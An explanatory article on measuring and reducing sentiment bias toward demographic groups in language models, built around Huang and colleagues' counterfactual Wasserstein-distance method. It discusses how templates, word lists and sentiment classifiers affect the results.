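# Measuring and reducing sentiment bias across demographic groups in language models with distributional distances

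## What sentiment bias in generated text is

Sentiment bias in generated text is a systematic difference in tone that depends on which group of people a prompt mentions. In *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, write 1,000 continuations of "My friend is a baker, and we" and 1,000 of "My friend is an accountant, and we". A commercial classifier from Google then rated how positive or negative each continuation was. The baker continuations were more positive on the whole, and the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two sets of scores was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. This distance is roughly how far the scores in one set would have to move, on average, for that set to match the other.

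Negative text about accountants does little harm, but Huang and colleagues also ran the same procedure with nationalities and people's names as the words that change, where bias could do more.

### Why one prompt gives many texts

A language model is a program that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given an opening, it assigns a probability to every word that could follow. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the opening "So long and thanks for", after which their illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, the computer draws one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the opening, and works out fresh probabilities for the word after that. Once it has drawn "all", the word "the" follows with probability 0.77. So about 34 runs in every 100 would begin "all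 the", and the rest would go some other way. (Strictly, models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

Each sampled token affects all the later ones, so two runs from the same prompt soon diverge. Huang and colleagues let each run continue for up to 50 tokens. They set the temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favors likely words, to 1.0, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. In one of the baker continuations they print, the friends bake a cake from scratch. In another, they are getting together to bake cookies, and the narrator ends with "This really sucks." One accountant text complains about hefty fees, while another reports a fairly calm discussion of taxation. Someone who compared a single baker text with a single accountant text could find either one more positive, depending on which texts they drew. The prompt determines only how likely each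 possible text is, so it takes many samples to see the pattern.

A sentiment score is a number from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive) that a classifier assigns to a text, which makes it possible to compare thousands of texts by tone. There are several ways to build such a classifier, including using a language model. Jurafsky and Martin describe putting a sentence such as "I like Jackie Chan" into a prompt that asks for its sentiment, then checking whether "positive" or "negative" is the more likely next word. Classifiers make mistakes, some of which depend on the group that the text mentions. Scoring 1,000 continuations of a prompt gives 1,000 numbers, which together form the sentiment distribution for that prompt. Two prompts can have the same average score but quite different distributions, for instance if one always produces bland text and the other produces a mixture of praise and abuse.

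### Changing one word and nothing else

The sensitive attribute is the characteristic that the experimenter varies, which is occupation in the opening example and gender, country or religion in other tests. Each value of the attribute has a token set, the list of words that stand for it. For the value "male", Huang and colleagues give "he", "his", "him", "husband" and "Paul" as examples. A template is the beginning of a sentence, with a slot for one of these words. A counterfactual prompt is a copy of a prompt that replaces the words from one token set with the matching words from another and changes nothing else.

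Let $x$ be a prompt and $\tilde{x}$ its counterfactual, which differs only in the group it mentions. The model samples a text $\mathrm{LM}(x)$ from $x$, and a sentiment classifier $f_s$ gives it the score $S(x) = f_s(\mathrm{LM}(x))$. Because the text is random, so is the score, and $P_S(x)$ is its distribution. Sentiment bias is the gap between $P_S(x)$ and $P_S(\tilde{x})$. Even two batches of samples from the same prompt would not match exactly, but a gap larger than chance would produce must come from the difference in group.

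"Counterfactual" has a narrower meaning here than in much of the fairness literature. Researchers studying counterfactual fairness usually ask how a decision about a person would have gone had that person belonged to another group, which requires a causal account of how the data about the person came about. Huang and colleagues model only the language model, with the prompt as its input. Anyone with access to the model can easily check the claim by swapping the word and sampling again, but the result doesn't explain why the word has that effect.

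### How a model picks up the difference

Sentiment bias most likely originates in the training text. A model learns by predicting the next word across an enormous body of writing, and it picks up whatever patterns help with prediction. For example, a model trained on many sentences like Jurafsky and Martin's "The professor said that he" may come to associate professors only with male pronouns.

Some of the difference in sentiment between a model's texts about two groups can come from subject matter rather than dislike. Huang and colleagues looked for the words that most distinguish a model's texts about one occupation from its texts about another. For "sheriff" compared with "designer", these words include police, county, law, officers and deputies. For "designer", they include fashion, collection, creative, London and clothes. A good model will sometimes mention the police when it writes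 about sheriffs. But police stories probably contain more crime and injury than fashion stories do, so a sentiment classifier will tend to score them lower.

Some of the difference in sentiment can also come from prejudice that writers put into the text. The first evidence for this comes from word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers and place words close together if people use them in similar contexts. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) describes a 2017 finding by Caliskan and colleagues that embeddings from large public sources such as Wikipedia and Google News reproduce the biases that psychologists find in people with the Implicit Association Test. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) repeated the test on embeddings with longer lists of emotion words and again found that European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African-American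 names were. A first name, unlike "sheriff", has little subject matter of its own, so a gap between names is harder to attribute to topic. But a sentiment distance can reflect both topic and prejudice, and the number alone doesn't show how much comes from each.

### Which harms sentiment can bear on

In a 2017 conference paper, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach distinguished two kinds of harm that machine learning can do to a group. According to *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020), allocational harm arises when an automated system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between social groups. Representational harm arises when a system portrays some groups less favourably than others, demeans them, or fails to recognise that they exist.

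Sentiment is relevant to the "less favourable light" part of the second definition. It can't measure the last part, because a model that never mentions a group unprompted leaves no texts to score, and a template that names the group hides the omission. Sentiment is also a coarse measure of stereotypes that involve one particular emotion. *Towards an Enhanced Understanding of Bias in Pre-trained Neural Language Models* (2022) calls these "affective harm" and gives the "angry black woman" stereotype as an example. A scale from negative to positive can score anger as negative, but it would score grief or fear much the same way.

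Sentiment bias can affect the allocation of resources such as loans and jobs only indirectly. Tone could affect who gets hired if, say, an employer relied on a model's summaries of job applications, but showing this would require measuring the employer's decisions. Researchers have often skipped this step. Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found 30 that gave allocational harm as a motive and only four that proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it. In 16% of the papers, the motivation conflated representational and allocational harm, usually by linking stereotypes to a hypothetical later effect on résumé screening. Blodgett and colleagues recommend treating representational harm as a harm in its own right, because language is one of the ways people label groups, pass on beliefs about them and maintain social hierarchies.

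A sentiment gap is not in itself a representational harm. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) borrows from the philosophy of language the distinction between the act someone performs in saying something, such as accusing or praising, and the effect of that act on people. It defines the harm as the effect, caused by particular kinds of act by the system. A sentiment score measures a property of the wording that often accompanies a demeaning act, rather than the act or its effect. Huang and colleagues say briefly that sentiment bias is a concern when applications such as dialogue agents use the text, and that the law or regulators may have to define what counts as fair. They offer a way to meet a fairness requirement that someone else has set.

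### Early findings

Researchers used word swaps in fixed sentences to test sentiment classifiers before they applied the method to generated text. In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) wrote eleven templates, filled them in to make 8,640 sentences, and ran the sentences through 219 systems that 50 teams had entered in a competition on rating emotion in tweets. A fair system should give "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking" the same score as the same sentence with "my dad". Depending on the emotion, about 75% to 86% of the systems consistently scored one gender higher. Of the 36 systems that rated how positive a text is, 29 rated sentences with European-American names as more positive and four rated those with African-American names as more positive. The gaps were mostly small, averaging no more than 0.03 on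 a scale from 0 to 1, though the largest reached 0.34. Kiritchenko and Mohammad do not determine what effect a small but consistent gap has in practice. Anyone who scores generated text with such a classifier must account for the classifier's bias as well as the language model's.

A year later, in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) studied programs that write text. In one pair of samples, GPT-2 continued "The man worked as" with a job as a car salesman at the local Wal-Mart, and "The woman worked as" with "a prostitute under the name of Hariya". Single samples prove little, so they also drew 500 for each combination of group and type of prompt. GPT-2 wrote more negatively about women than about men when the prompts concerned work, but more negatively about men when they concerned a person's reputation, such as "was known for". With both types of prompt,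 it wrote more negatively about Black people than about white people, and about gay people than about straight people. Because the direction of the gender result depended on the type of prompt, a result from any one prompt is weak evidence.

Sheng and colleagues also objected to using sentiment to measure bias. Two popular sentiment analysers rated a sentence about someone who "worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral. They therefore proposed scoring regard, which is how favourably a text presents the person or group it mentions, and concluded that studies relying on sentiment may understate the bias.

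In 2020 OpenAI tested GPT-3 for differences in sentiment by race, citing Huang and colleagues' finding on occupations as a reason for the test. The researchers used three openings, including "The {race} man was very" and "People would describe the {race} person as", and sampled 800 texts for each combination of opening and racial term. They then took the words that appeared disproportionately often with each race and looked them up in a dictionary that scores sentiment from −100 to 100, where "horrid" scores −87.5 and "sloping" scores 0. Across seven models of different sizes, "Asian" ranked highest in sentiment in three and "Black" ranked lowest in five. The differences narrowed slightly in the larger models.

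OpenAI's researchers attached two caveats to their GPT-3 results. The prompts told the models to talk about race, so the results do not show how race comes up unprompted. Word counts can also reflect history rather than hostility, since a passage about slavery will contain many negative words without being hostile to Black people. Both caveats apply well beyond GPT-3, because every template that names a group invites text about that group, and a classifier that scores whole sentences may also rate a sober account of slavery as negative.

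The GPT-3 test only produced a ranking. Huang and colleagues go further by comparing whole distributions of sentiment scores and using the comparison to guide training. They choose prompts, sample the model's response to each one several times, and score the samples with a classifier. They then measure the Wasserstein distance between the scores for one group and those for another, and average many such distances into a single summary score for the model. A training penalty is meant to lower that score. A poor choice at any of these steps, such as a lopsided list of countries or a classifier biased against certain names, can improve the score without making the model fairer in real use, where people write prompts that no template anticipated.

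## Choosing the groups, the words and the prompts to compare

To measure sentiment bias, a researcher must first decide which groups to compare, which words will stand for each group, and which sentence openings to put those words in. Huang and colleagues call this set of decisions a fairness specification. Each score applies to one specification, and a different list of countries or a differently worded opening can change it substantially.

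### The swap rule

For gender, Huang and colleagues use the values female and male, noting in a footnote that they treat gender as binary. They write $\phi(a)$ for the set of tokens associated with a value $a$, and $\tilde{x} = \mathrm{cf}(x, a, \tilde{a})$ for the counterfactual that changes a prompt $x$ from group $a$ to group $\tilde{a}$. The swap replaces every word of $x$ in $\phi(a)$, including any outside the template's slot.

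One of their templates for names is "[Name] said he/she feels", which becomes "Jake said he feels" when "Jake" fills the slot. Suppose the male token set contains "Jake" and "he", and the female set has "Molly" and "she" in the corresponding positions. Both words then change, and the counterfactual is "Molly said she feels". Changing only the name would give "Molly said he feels", which introduces a second person, and the model might go on to write about him instead of Molly.

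In longer sentences, the same rule can change more than the speaker's gender. It turns "Jake said his wife had left him" into "Molly said her wife had left her". "Wife" stays because it isn't in the male token set, so the couple changes from a man and a woman to two women. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018), whose definition of fairness Huang and colleagues extend, swaps in both directions. Applied to whole word lists, a two-way swap would also turn "wife" into "husband". Neither method resolves "her", which corresponds to "his" in some sentences and "him" in others, so a program that goes from female to male needs some grammar as well as a list.

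### What Huang and colleagues chose

They tested three attributes. For each one they wrote ten templates, and they drew 1,000 continuations for every combination of template and word.

| Attribute | Values | How they chose them | Texts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 10 countries | Most positive or most negative texts from the baseline model | 100,000 |
| Occupation | 29 occupations | From a 2018 word list by Zhao and colleagues | 290,000 |
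| Name | 17 male and 17 female names | Random choice among common US names | 340,000 |

The ten countries are Syria, Iran, Libya, Pakistan, Iraq, Denmark, Iceland, Finland, Chile and Italy. Huang and colleagues ran the baseline model (the language model before any attempt to reduce its bias) on a much longer list and kept the names at the two extremes, which raises the measured gap. Suppose five of the countries are at the low end and five at the high end, with a distance of 0.02 between two countries at the same end and 0.20 between countries at opposite ends. Of the 45 pairs, 25 contain one country from each end, so the average distance is 0.12. If we add ten countries from the middle, each 0.10 from either end and 0.02 from one another, the average over all 190 pairs falls to about 0.09, although the model is the same.

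Extreme countries are a sensible choice for testing whether a training penalty can close a wide gap, but a poor basis for judging how differently a model treats a typical pair of countries. The list has no country from sub-Saharan Africa, East Asia or North America, so a model could produce contemptuous text about Nigeria and still get a good score. Because the list was chosen using the baseline model, a model trained on other text may have its widest gaps between other countries.

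The 29 occupations range from cleaner, nurse and secretary to lawyer, physician and CEO. They form 406 pairs, so each pair has a weight of about 0.25% in the average, compared with more than 2% for each pair of countries. A very large gap between two occupations would therefore barely change the score. This is one reason a lower score for occupations than for countries may not mean that a model is fairer about occupations.

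The templates matter too, because each one steers the model towards a different subject. "I saw news about [Country] today, and" tends to elicit an account of events, "People from [Country] are" a generalisation about people, and "A musician from [Country] is coming next week, and" a statement about one person. The final score averages over all of these, so it mixes a model's tone towards a country with its tone towards that country's citizens. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that templates can lack sensitivity to context and that testing with them is "necessarily limited and not comprehensive". They kept the templates out of the training data so that a model could not score well just by having trained on them.

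### What a first name gives away

Huang and colleagues drew names "from different ethnicity groups in US". Most American readers would probably associate Connor, Wyatt, Molly and Claire with white people, and Malik, Willie, Jamal, Diamond, Asia and Raven with Black people. On that reading, each list has 14 names associated with white people and three associated with Black people.

How much a gender comparison also measures race then depends on how the names are paired. The three names that suggest a Black person come last in both lists, so pairing names by position matches Malik with Diamond and keeps the apparent race the same. Pairing every male name with every female name gives 289 pairs, and in 84 of them the swap changes the apparent race along with the gender. The group fairness score, by contrast, can hide racial bias. It compares the pooled sentiment scores of each group with those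 of all groups together, treating all 17 male names as one group and all 17 female names as another. If a model wrote more harshly about Jamal and Raven than about Jake and Molly, the two pools could still look identical, and the score would be close to zero.

Names also suggest age, because they go in and out of fashion. Heather was most popular in the United States in the 1970s, and Emma about thirty years later. Names can also suggest class. A model may have picked up any of these associations, and a researcher can't tell from a sentiment gap between two names which association produced it.

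Another problem is that the three female names at the end of the list are also ordinary words. After "In this news article, Asia", a model may well write about the continent. Holly and Heather have second meanings too, but they are two names out of 14. A comparison of the two sets of female names would therefore partly compare text about people with text about gemstones, continents and birds. Huang and colleagues suggest studying ethnicity, and groups defined by several attributes at once, in later work. That would need longer lists, with enough names for each combination of race and gender that one odd name has little effect on the result.

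### Groups that writers usually leave unnamed

Writers rarely mention a characteristic that they expect readers to assume. A newspaper in a mostly white country may describe one person as "a Black man" and a white person as just "a man". Linguists call the second form unmarked. If a researcher compares "The Black person could" with "The white person could", the second prompt isn't typical of writing about white people, because most of it never uses the word "white".

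DeepMind, where most of Huang's co-authors worked, ran into this in 2021 when it applied the method to its language model Gopher. For race and religion, the researchers added a version of each template with no group word, such as "The person could". The nouns Gopher used disproportionately often with "White" included "racist", "privilege" and "racism", whereas those it used with no group word were general ones such as "life", "time" and "car". The texts for "White" were low in sentiment, most likely because people tend to write the word when they are already discussing racism. The researchers warn against swapping demographic terms without considering which ones writers normally leave out.

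A prompt that names no group isn't a neutral baseline either, since readers and models may assume a default group. Written Chinese, for example, has a default plural "they" for men and mixed groups, and another for women only. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2025) compared the sentiment of texts that several Chinese models wrote for each form. In models with extra training in following instructions, hostility towards "them" was more consistently elevated with the default form than with the feminine one. A researcher who used the default form as the baseline would have compared the feminine form with the more hostile one.

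### Swaps that make odd or false sentences

Some sentences stop making sense when only the group name changes. Garg and colleagues give the pair "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple". Replacing only "Christians" with "Jews" in the first sentence produces "Jews go to church", which is mostly false. The researcher also has to replace "church" with "temple", and a list of group names doesn't include those words.

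The country templates avoid outright falsehoods but can still produce odd sentences. "My wife just got an exciting new job in Denmark" is an ordinary sentence. The same sentence about Syria is much rarer, and a model may continue it as the story of a war reporter or an aid worker. Some of the distance between the two sets of texts would then come from how unusual the opening is. The problem gets worse in training, where Huang and colleagues swap countries in news and Wikipedia articles instead of templates. "Reykjavik is the capital of Iceland" could become "Reykjavik is the capital of Syria".

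*Bring Your Own Prompts* (Bouchard, 2024) points out several limits of word lists: terms differ between languages and cultures and change over time, age and disability are hard to represent with a list of words, and it is hard to say which words correspond to "he" and "she" for some identities, such as non-binary ones.

### How much the wording changes the result

Two templates that mean nearly the same thing can give different answers. DeepMind's researchers found this when they tested whether Gopher and its smaller versions associated occupations with men or women. They gave each model an opening such as "The nurse was a" and added up the probabilities of female words ("woman", "mother", "girlfriend") and male words that could come next. Their measure for one occupation was

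$$B = \log \frac{\text{total probability of the female words}}{\text{total probability of the male words}}$$

If the female words have a total probability of 0.02 and the male words 0.04, $B$ is $\log 0.5$, or about −0.69, which indicates a lean towards men. The bias score is the absolute value of $B$ averaged over 76 occupations. This score fell slightly as the models got larger when the template used "was", but showed no such trend when it used "is". Using only "male" and "female" as the gendered words also gave a substantially lower score than using the full lists. This test measures word probabilities rather than sentiment, but it uses the same kind of template, and someone who had tried only "was" could have concluded that larger models are less biased.

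Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, studied the problem more systematically. They wrote 40 paraphrases of seven templates that Kiritchenko and Mohammad had written for testing sentiment classifiers. For example, "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" became "[person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation". They trained a sentiment classifier and tested, for each version, whether its scores for sentences about men and women differed by a statistically significant amount. The result differed from that of the original template for 13 of the 40 paraphrases. Nine lost a significant gap in favour of men, three gained one, and one reversed the direction of the gap.

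That is a high rate of disagreement for sentences that say the same thing, though the direction of the bias was more consistent than its significance. The classifier scored men significantly higher in 28 of the 40 rewrites and women significantly higher in one. The rate of disagreement also varied by template. All six rewrites of the "situation" template gave the same result as the original, while four of the seven rewrites of another template gave a different one. These results are therefore mainly a reason to doubt conclusions that rest on a single template.

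Seshadri and colleagues found larger swings in a fill-in-the-blank task. They measured the share of positive character traits that the model linked more strongly to male words than to female ones. The share was 22% when the template used "is", 67% when it used "was", and 6% when it used "can be described as". *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022), which tested more models and more varied rewrites, reports results consistent with theirs. Neither study had a model write freely after the template, as Huang and colleagues do. The effect could be larger in free writing, since a small change in the opening can change the direction of the 50 tokens that follow. Sheng and colleagues' results suggest this, because the gender gap they found in GPT-2 reversed between prompts about work and prompts about reputation.

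A natural remedy is to use more templates, even at the cost of fewer samples from each. Let $M$ be the number of templates and $n$ the number of texts per group for each one. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true gap from one template to another, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of individual sentiment scores. If the templates are a fair sample of the openings the researcher cares about, the variance of the average gap in mean sentiment is

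$$\frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{Mn}$$

Drawing more texts per template shrinks only the second term. For example, if $\tau = 0.05$ and $\sigma = 0.3$, Huang and colleagues' design of ten templates with 1,000 texts each gives a standard error of about 0.016. Thirty templates with 100 texts each give about 0.012, with less than a third as much text. DeepMind's researchers reached the same conclusion by trial. After preliminary runs with 100 and 800 samples per prompt, they settled on 100 and used at least 30 templates for each attribute.

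Even a larger set of similar templates may not resemble what users type. Bouchard compared five sets of prompts on five recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and computed the Wasserstein distance between sentiment scores for male and female versions. For GPT-4o mini, the distance was 0.003 on open-ended templates modelled on those of Huang and colleagues, and 0.002 on requests to summarise a dialogue. It was 0.137 on prompts that expressed a gender stereotype and asked the model whether it agreed. Testing only the templates would have made the model look almost unbiased. Bouchard recommends testing with prompts from the intended use. This is good advice for a company that summarises clinical notes, but it is harder to follow for a public chatbot because nobody knows in advance what people will ask.

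### Having a model write the prompts

Newer work uses language models to produce many counterfactual prompts. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework called CAFFE, which starts from CrowS-Pairs, a public collection of 1,508 sentence pairs. In each pair, one sentence states a stereotype about a disadvantaged group and the other makes the same claim about an advantaged group. GPT-4o mini reduces each pair to a topic and two groups, for example "emotional sensitivity", "gay men" and "straight men", and the researchers correct its mistakes by hand.

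GPT-4o mini then writes pairs of prompts about the topic, such as "How does emotional sensitivity affect the lived experiences of gay men?" and the same question about straight men. It writes pairs for four kinds of request: a question, a recommendation, a direction and a clarification. Parziale and colleagues kept adding prompts until new ones added almost no new vocabulary. Twelve were usually enough, so they used twelve pairs for each topic and kind of request, or 72,384 pairs in all. The prompts cover age, disability and socioeconomic status, which Huang and colleagues' lists leave out, and they vary in structure far more than ten fixed templates do.

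CAFFE compares the meaning of two answers, not their sentiment, and its results depend heavily on how it measures meaning. A pair fails the test if the similarity of the answers is below 0.9. For GPT-4o mini, a measure based on which words occur together failed 75% of the pairs, whereas one based on the language model BERT failed at most 6.32% in any category. Parziale and colleagues adopted the first measure because it flagged the most problems. But two answers to the same question would also differ in wording, so the 75% figure means little without knowing how often such pairs fail. Parziale and colleagues also note that two different answers can both be appropriate. A researcher could use the prompts to measure sentiment bias too, by sampling many answers to each and comparing the distributions of sentiment. Even then, it isn't obvious that a question about the lives of gay men and one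 about the lives of straight men should get equally positive answers.

### Whether equal sentiment is the right goal

Huang and colleagues call a model fair for sentiment if the Wasserstein distance between its sentiment distributions for a prompt and for each of the prompt's counterfactuals stays below some small number $\epsilon$. This standard is easy to defend for names, because nothing about being called Jamal rather than Jake justifies a harsher text. It is more doubtful for countries. Gopher's characteristic verbs for Syria included "flee" and "escape", while those for Iceland included "visit" and "eat". DeepMind's researchers warn that enforcing equal sentiment across countries might erase historical and political context. A model that wrote as positively about Syria as about Iceland would mislead readers about the war.

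The warning applies to some templates much more than to others. After "I saw news about Syria today, and", a gloomy text may be accurate. After "A musician from Syria is coming next week, and", the war is a poor reason to write less warmly about the musician. Equal sentiment would be a reasonable requirement in the second case but not in the first, but an average over all ten templates counts differences in both as bias.

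Bouchard argues that a system giving career advice should say the same thing to students of any gender or race, but that clinical guidance may rightly differ by sex, for instance about which screening tests to have. Bouchard's framework therefore drops every comparison between counterfactual prompts for clinical guidance, including the one for sentiment, and keeps only the checks for toxic and stereotyped text. Dropping the sentiment comparison seems to go too far, because two patients can need different tests and still deserve the same tone. Comparing tone could catch a system whose replies to women were brusque.

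A different objection applies to occupations, which aren't protected groups. Discrimination law generally covers characteristics such as sex, race, religion and national origin. Bouchard likewise treats a prompt about "a good CEO" as one that mentions no protected group, and wouldn't run a counterfactual test on it. The best argument for including occupations is that some stand in for gender. Gopher, for example, associated "sheriff" strongly with men, and "nurse" and "secretary" with women. But a researcher worried about gender can test it directly, which avoids the large differences in subject matter between prompts about a sheriff and a designer.

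Garg and colleagues met the same difficulty in classifiers that detect toxic comments. One classifier rated "Some people are gay" as 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" as 2%, when the two should score the same. But "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" isn't, so a good classifier should score them differently. They call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals, and argue that requiring equal scores for them could harm the more vulnerable group, since a classifier might equalize the scores by rating the insult as non-toxic.

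Garg and colleagues leave asymmetric pairs out of the requirement. No general rule identifies these pairs, because the asymmetry depends on the task and on the culture of the people who will use the system. As a rough substitute, Garg and colleagues concentrate on comments that human raters judged non-toxic, since swapping the group in such a comment will seldom turn it into an attack. Prompts for generated text have no comparable labels. Someone would have to decide, template by template, whether an opening such as "Syria is" should lead to equally positive text about every country.

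Another objection applies to the swap itself. Garg and colleagues cite Issa Kohler-Hausmann, who argued in 2019 that it may make little sense to speak of changing a person's race while holding everything else fixed. If race is a social construction, it partly consists in where people live, how others treat them and what opportunities they have, so these can't be held fixed while race changes. Garg and colleagues reply that they change words in a text, not a person's identity, and that changing a word is a well-defined operation. Huang and colleagues can give the same answer, because their causal model covers only the language model and its input. This answer defends the experiment, but it means the result shows only that the word "Jamal" changes the output. Whether the model treats Black people worse in text that never uses such a name remains open.

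These disputes raise a more basic question of what justifies any target. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, address it for a different bias, in which people a model invents when the prompt leaves their demographics open. They had six models each create "a CEO in the United States" 30 times, and between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Women make up 33.0% of US chief executives and 49.8% of the population, and the outputs alone can't settle which figure, if either, the model should match. Zheng and colleagues conclude that choosing the target is part of the fairness evaluation and needs its own justification. Their argument doesn't cover how a model portrays a group named in the prompt, but equal sentiment is also a target, and there are alternatives to it. One is that a text should be as positive as an accurate text on the subject would be, although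 there is no agreed way to measure that.

Huang and colleagues grant that it is hard to say what ideal behaviour would be, and they leave the specification to someone else, such as a regulator. This is a fair division of labour, and it means that a bad list of countries is no argument against the method. But no regulator had supplied a list, so they wrote their own, and DeepMind's researchers then reused the same countries and occupations for Gopher. The form of the specification also limits what a regulator could ask for, because it sets one tolerance, $\epsilon$, for every pair of groups and treats a distance of zero as ideal. A regulator who wanted to allow more negative news about Syria, but not a more negative tone towards Syrian musicians, would have to write a separate specification for each kind of sentence.

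## Scoring the sentiment of the samples

Huang and colleagues' design produces far more texts than people could rate, so classifiers must score them. If a classifier consistently misjudges texts about one group, its errors also distort the fairness scores.

### Three classifiers

Huang and colleagues scored the texts with three classifiers that work in different ways. One is Google's Cloud sentiment API, a commercial service that rates a text from −1 to 1. Adding 1 and halving the result converts the rating to the 0-to-1 scale, so −0.4 becomes 0.3.

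Another classifier is built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Huang and colleagues trained it further on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews that people labelled by sentiment. It then correctly labelled 92.7% of the collection's validation sentences.

The simplest of the three only counts words. It uses a list of positive and negative opinion words from a 2004 paper by Hu and Liu. If a text contains $p$ positive words and $n$ negative ones, its score is

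$$s = \frac{p}{p+n}$$

and a text with no opinion words gets 0.5. For example, one generated text about a new sheriff includes "I made a good error of judgment this fall" and goes on to complain that the writer "can't get positive advice". "Good" and "positive" are positive words and "error" is a negative one, so the score is 2/3, or about 0.67. Most people would call the text negative, but the count ignores "can't". In the baker continuation that ends "This really sucks", the last word alone is enough to bring the score down to 0.

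| Classifier | Accuracy on film reviews | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud API | Not reported | 0.75 |
| BERT | 92.7% | 0.79 |
| Opinion-word count | 69.6% | 0.67 |

Two people labelled each of 100 random texts from the language model's output as negative (0), neutral (0.5) or positive (1). Huang and colleagues used rank correlation to compare each text's average label with each classifier's score. A correlation of 1 means that the people and the classifier put the texts in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

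These correlations are reasonably high given that the raters agreed only moderately with each other. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But Huang and colleagues dropped any text that a rater called partly positive and partly negative, and such texts are probably the hardest to score. The sample of 100 texts is also too small to show that BERT is better than Google's service, since the 95% interval around 0.79 runs from about 0.70 to 0.85.

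Huang and colleagues included the opinion-word count, despite its low accuracy, because the other two classifiers may be biased. Google's service and BERT were both trained on text, and could have learned that certain names or countries tend to appear in negative passages. The opinion-word list contains none of the group words in the test, so the word "Syria" can't affect the score directly.

Measuring the results only with Google's service would also have risked circularity. One of the two training penalties, sentiment regularisation, relies on a small classifier that Huang and colleagues trained on labels from that service, so a model could have improved its score by fitting the service's quirks. The other two classifiers provide a partly independent check.

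The choice of classifier can change the measured sentiment considerably. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) applied three tools to the same 112,000 short texts. RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, rated 39.7% of them positive and 16.9% negative. VADER, which combines a word list with some rules of grammar, rated 48.8% positive and 14.2% negative. LIWC, another word list, rated 43.5% positive and 9.5% negative. Classifiers also spread their scores differently between 0 and 1, so distances calculated from different classifiers' scores aren't directly comparable.

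### How a biased classifier distorts the comparison

Let $T_a$ be the average score that careful readers would give to the texts about group $a$, and let $e_a$ be the classifier's average error on those texts. The measured gap between groups $a$ and $b$ is then

$$(T_a - T_b) + (e_a - e_b)$$

An error that affects both groups equally cancels out. But suppose a classifier scores texts 0.03 too low whenever they mention Jamal and makes no such error for Jake. If the language model writes equally positively about both, the measured gap is 0.03 even though there is no real gap. If the model writes 0.03 more positively about Jamal, the measured gap is zero, which hides a real difference. If it writes 0.03 more negatively about Jamal, the measured gap is 0.06, twice the real one.

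Averaging over many pairs of names doesn't solve this problem, because a distance can't be negative. False gaps raise the average whichever name they favour.

The error can also come from subject matter. A classifier trained on film reviews may misjudge the flat language of a police report, and a language model writes more police reports about sheriffs than about designers. Removing the word "sheriff" would not correct this error.

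### Tests of the classifiers themselves

The best evidence on classifier bias comes from matched sentences like those in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's study of 219 systems. Seven of the study's eleven templates contain an emotion word, as in "[Person] feels angry", and the other four are neutral, as in "I saw [person] in the market". For each system, they compared 1,584 pairs of scores for gender and 144 for race. They used a strict significance threshold because they ran 438 tests.

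Of the 36 systems that rated how positive a text is, 22 gave consistently higher scores to sentences about women, nine to sentences about men, and five showed no significant difference. A classifier that scores sentences about women higher would make a language model's texts about women seem more positive than they are, and could therefore hide part of the harshness towards women that Sheng and colleagues found in GPT-2's texts about work.

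Most of the systems without a significant gender gap did poorly at the main task of rating tweets. On the four tasks that measured specific emotions, their scores for matched sentences differed more than those of the other systems, by about 0.04 on average. These differences had no consistent direction, so the lack of a significant gap reflected noise rather than fairness. Gaps tended to be larger on the neutral sentences than on the full set, which is a concern because much generated text is bland.

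Kiritchenko and Mohammad also tested a simple system that learned only from the words in the labelled tweets. It showed a small bias too, so at least some of the problem comes from the labelled data.

Classifiers have improved since 2018. In *Bias Beyond English*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023) worked with native speakers to adapt the templates to Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German. They trained BERT models and simpler classifiers, which learn a weight for each word, on Amazon reviews rated one to five stars. The simpler classifiers were the most biased in every language, though sometimes against men rather than women. In German, changing the person from the majority to a minority could move their rating from very positive to very negative. The BERT models' ratings mostly changed less, such as from neutral to negative.

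Huang and colleagues' word count also looks at single words, but it uses a fixed list of opinion words, so that result isn't evidence against it. The simple classifiers in *Bias Beyond English* learned a weight for every word in the reviews, including words for groups of people. The result does suggest caution about applying the method outside English, because classifiers in the other four languages tended to be more biased than the English ones.

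When a language has little labelled data, a common shortcut is to use a sentiment classifier trained in another language, but this can make the bias worse. In *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023) trained a multilingual version of BERT to classify sentiment in English reviews, then applied it directly to other languages. It was at least as biased as a classifier trained in the target language, and racial bias changed the most. They also found that bias varied substantially between training runs that differed only in their random starting point, even though accuracy stayed stable. An accuracy figure such as 92.7% therefore doesn't show how biased a classifier is.

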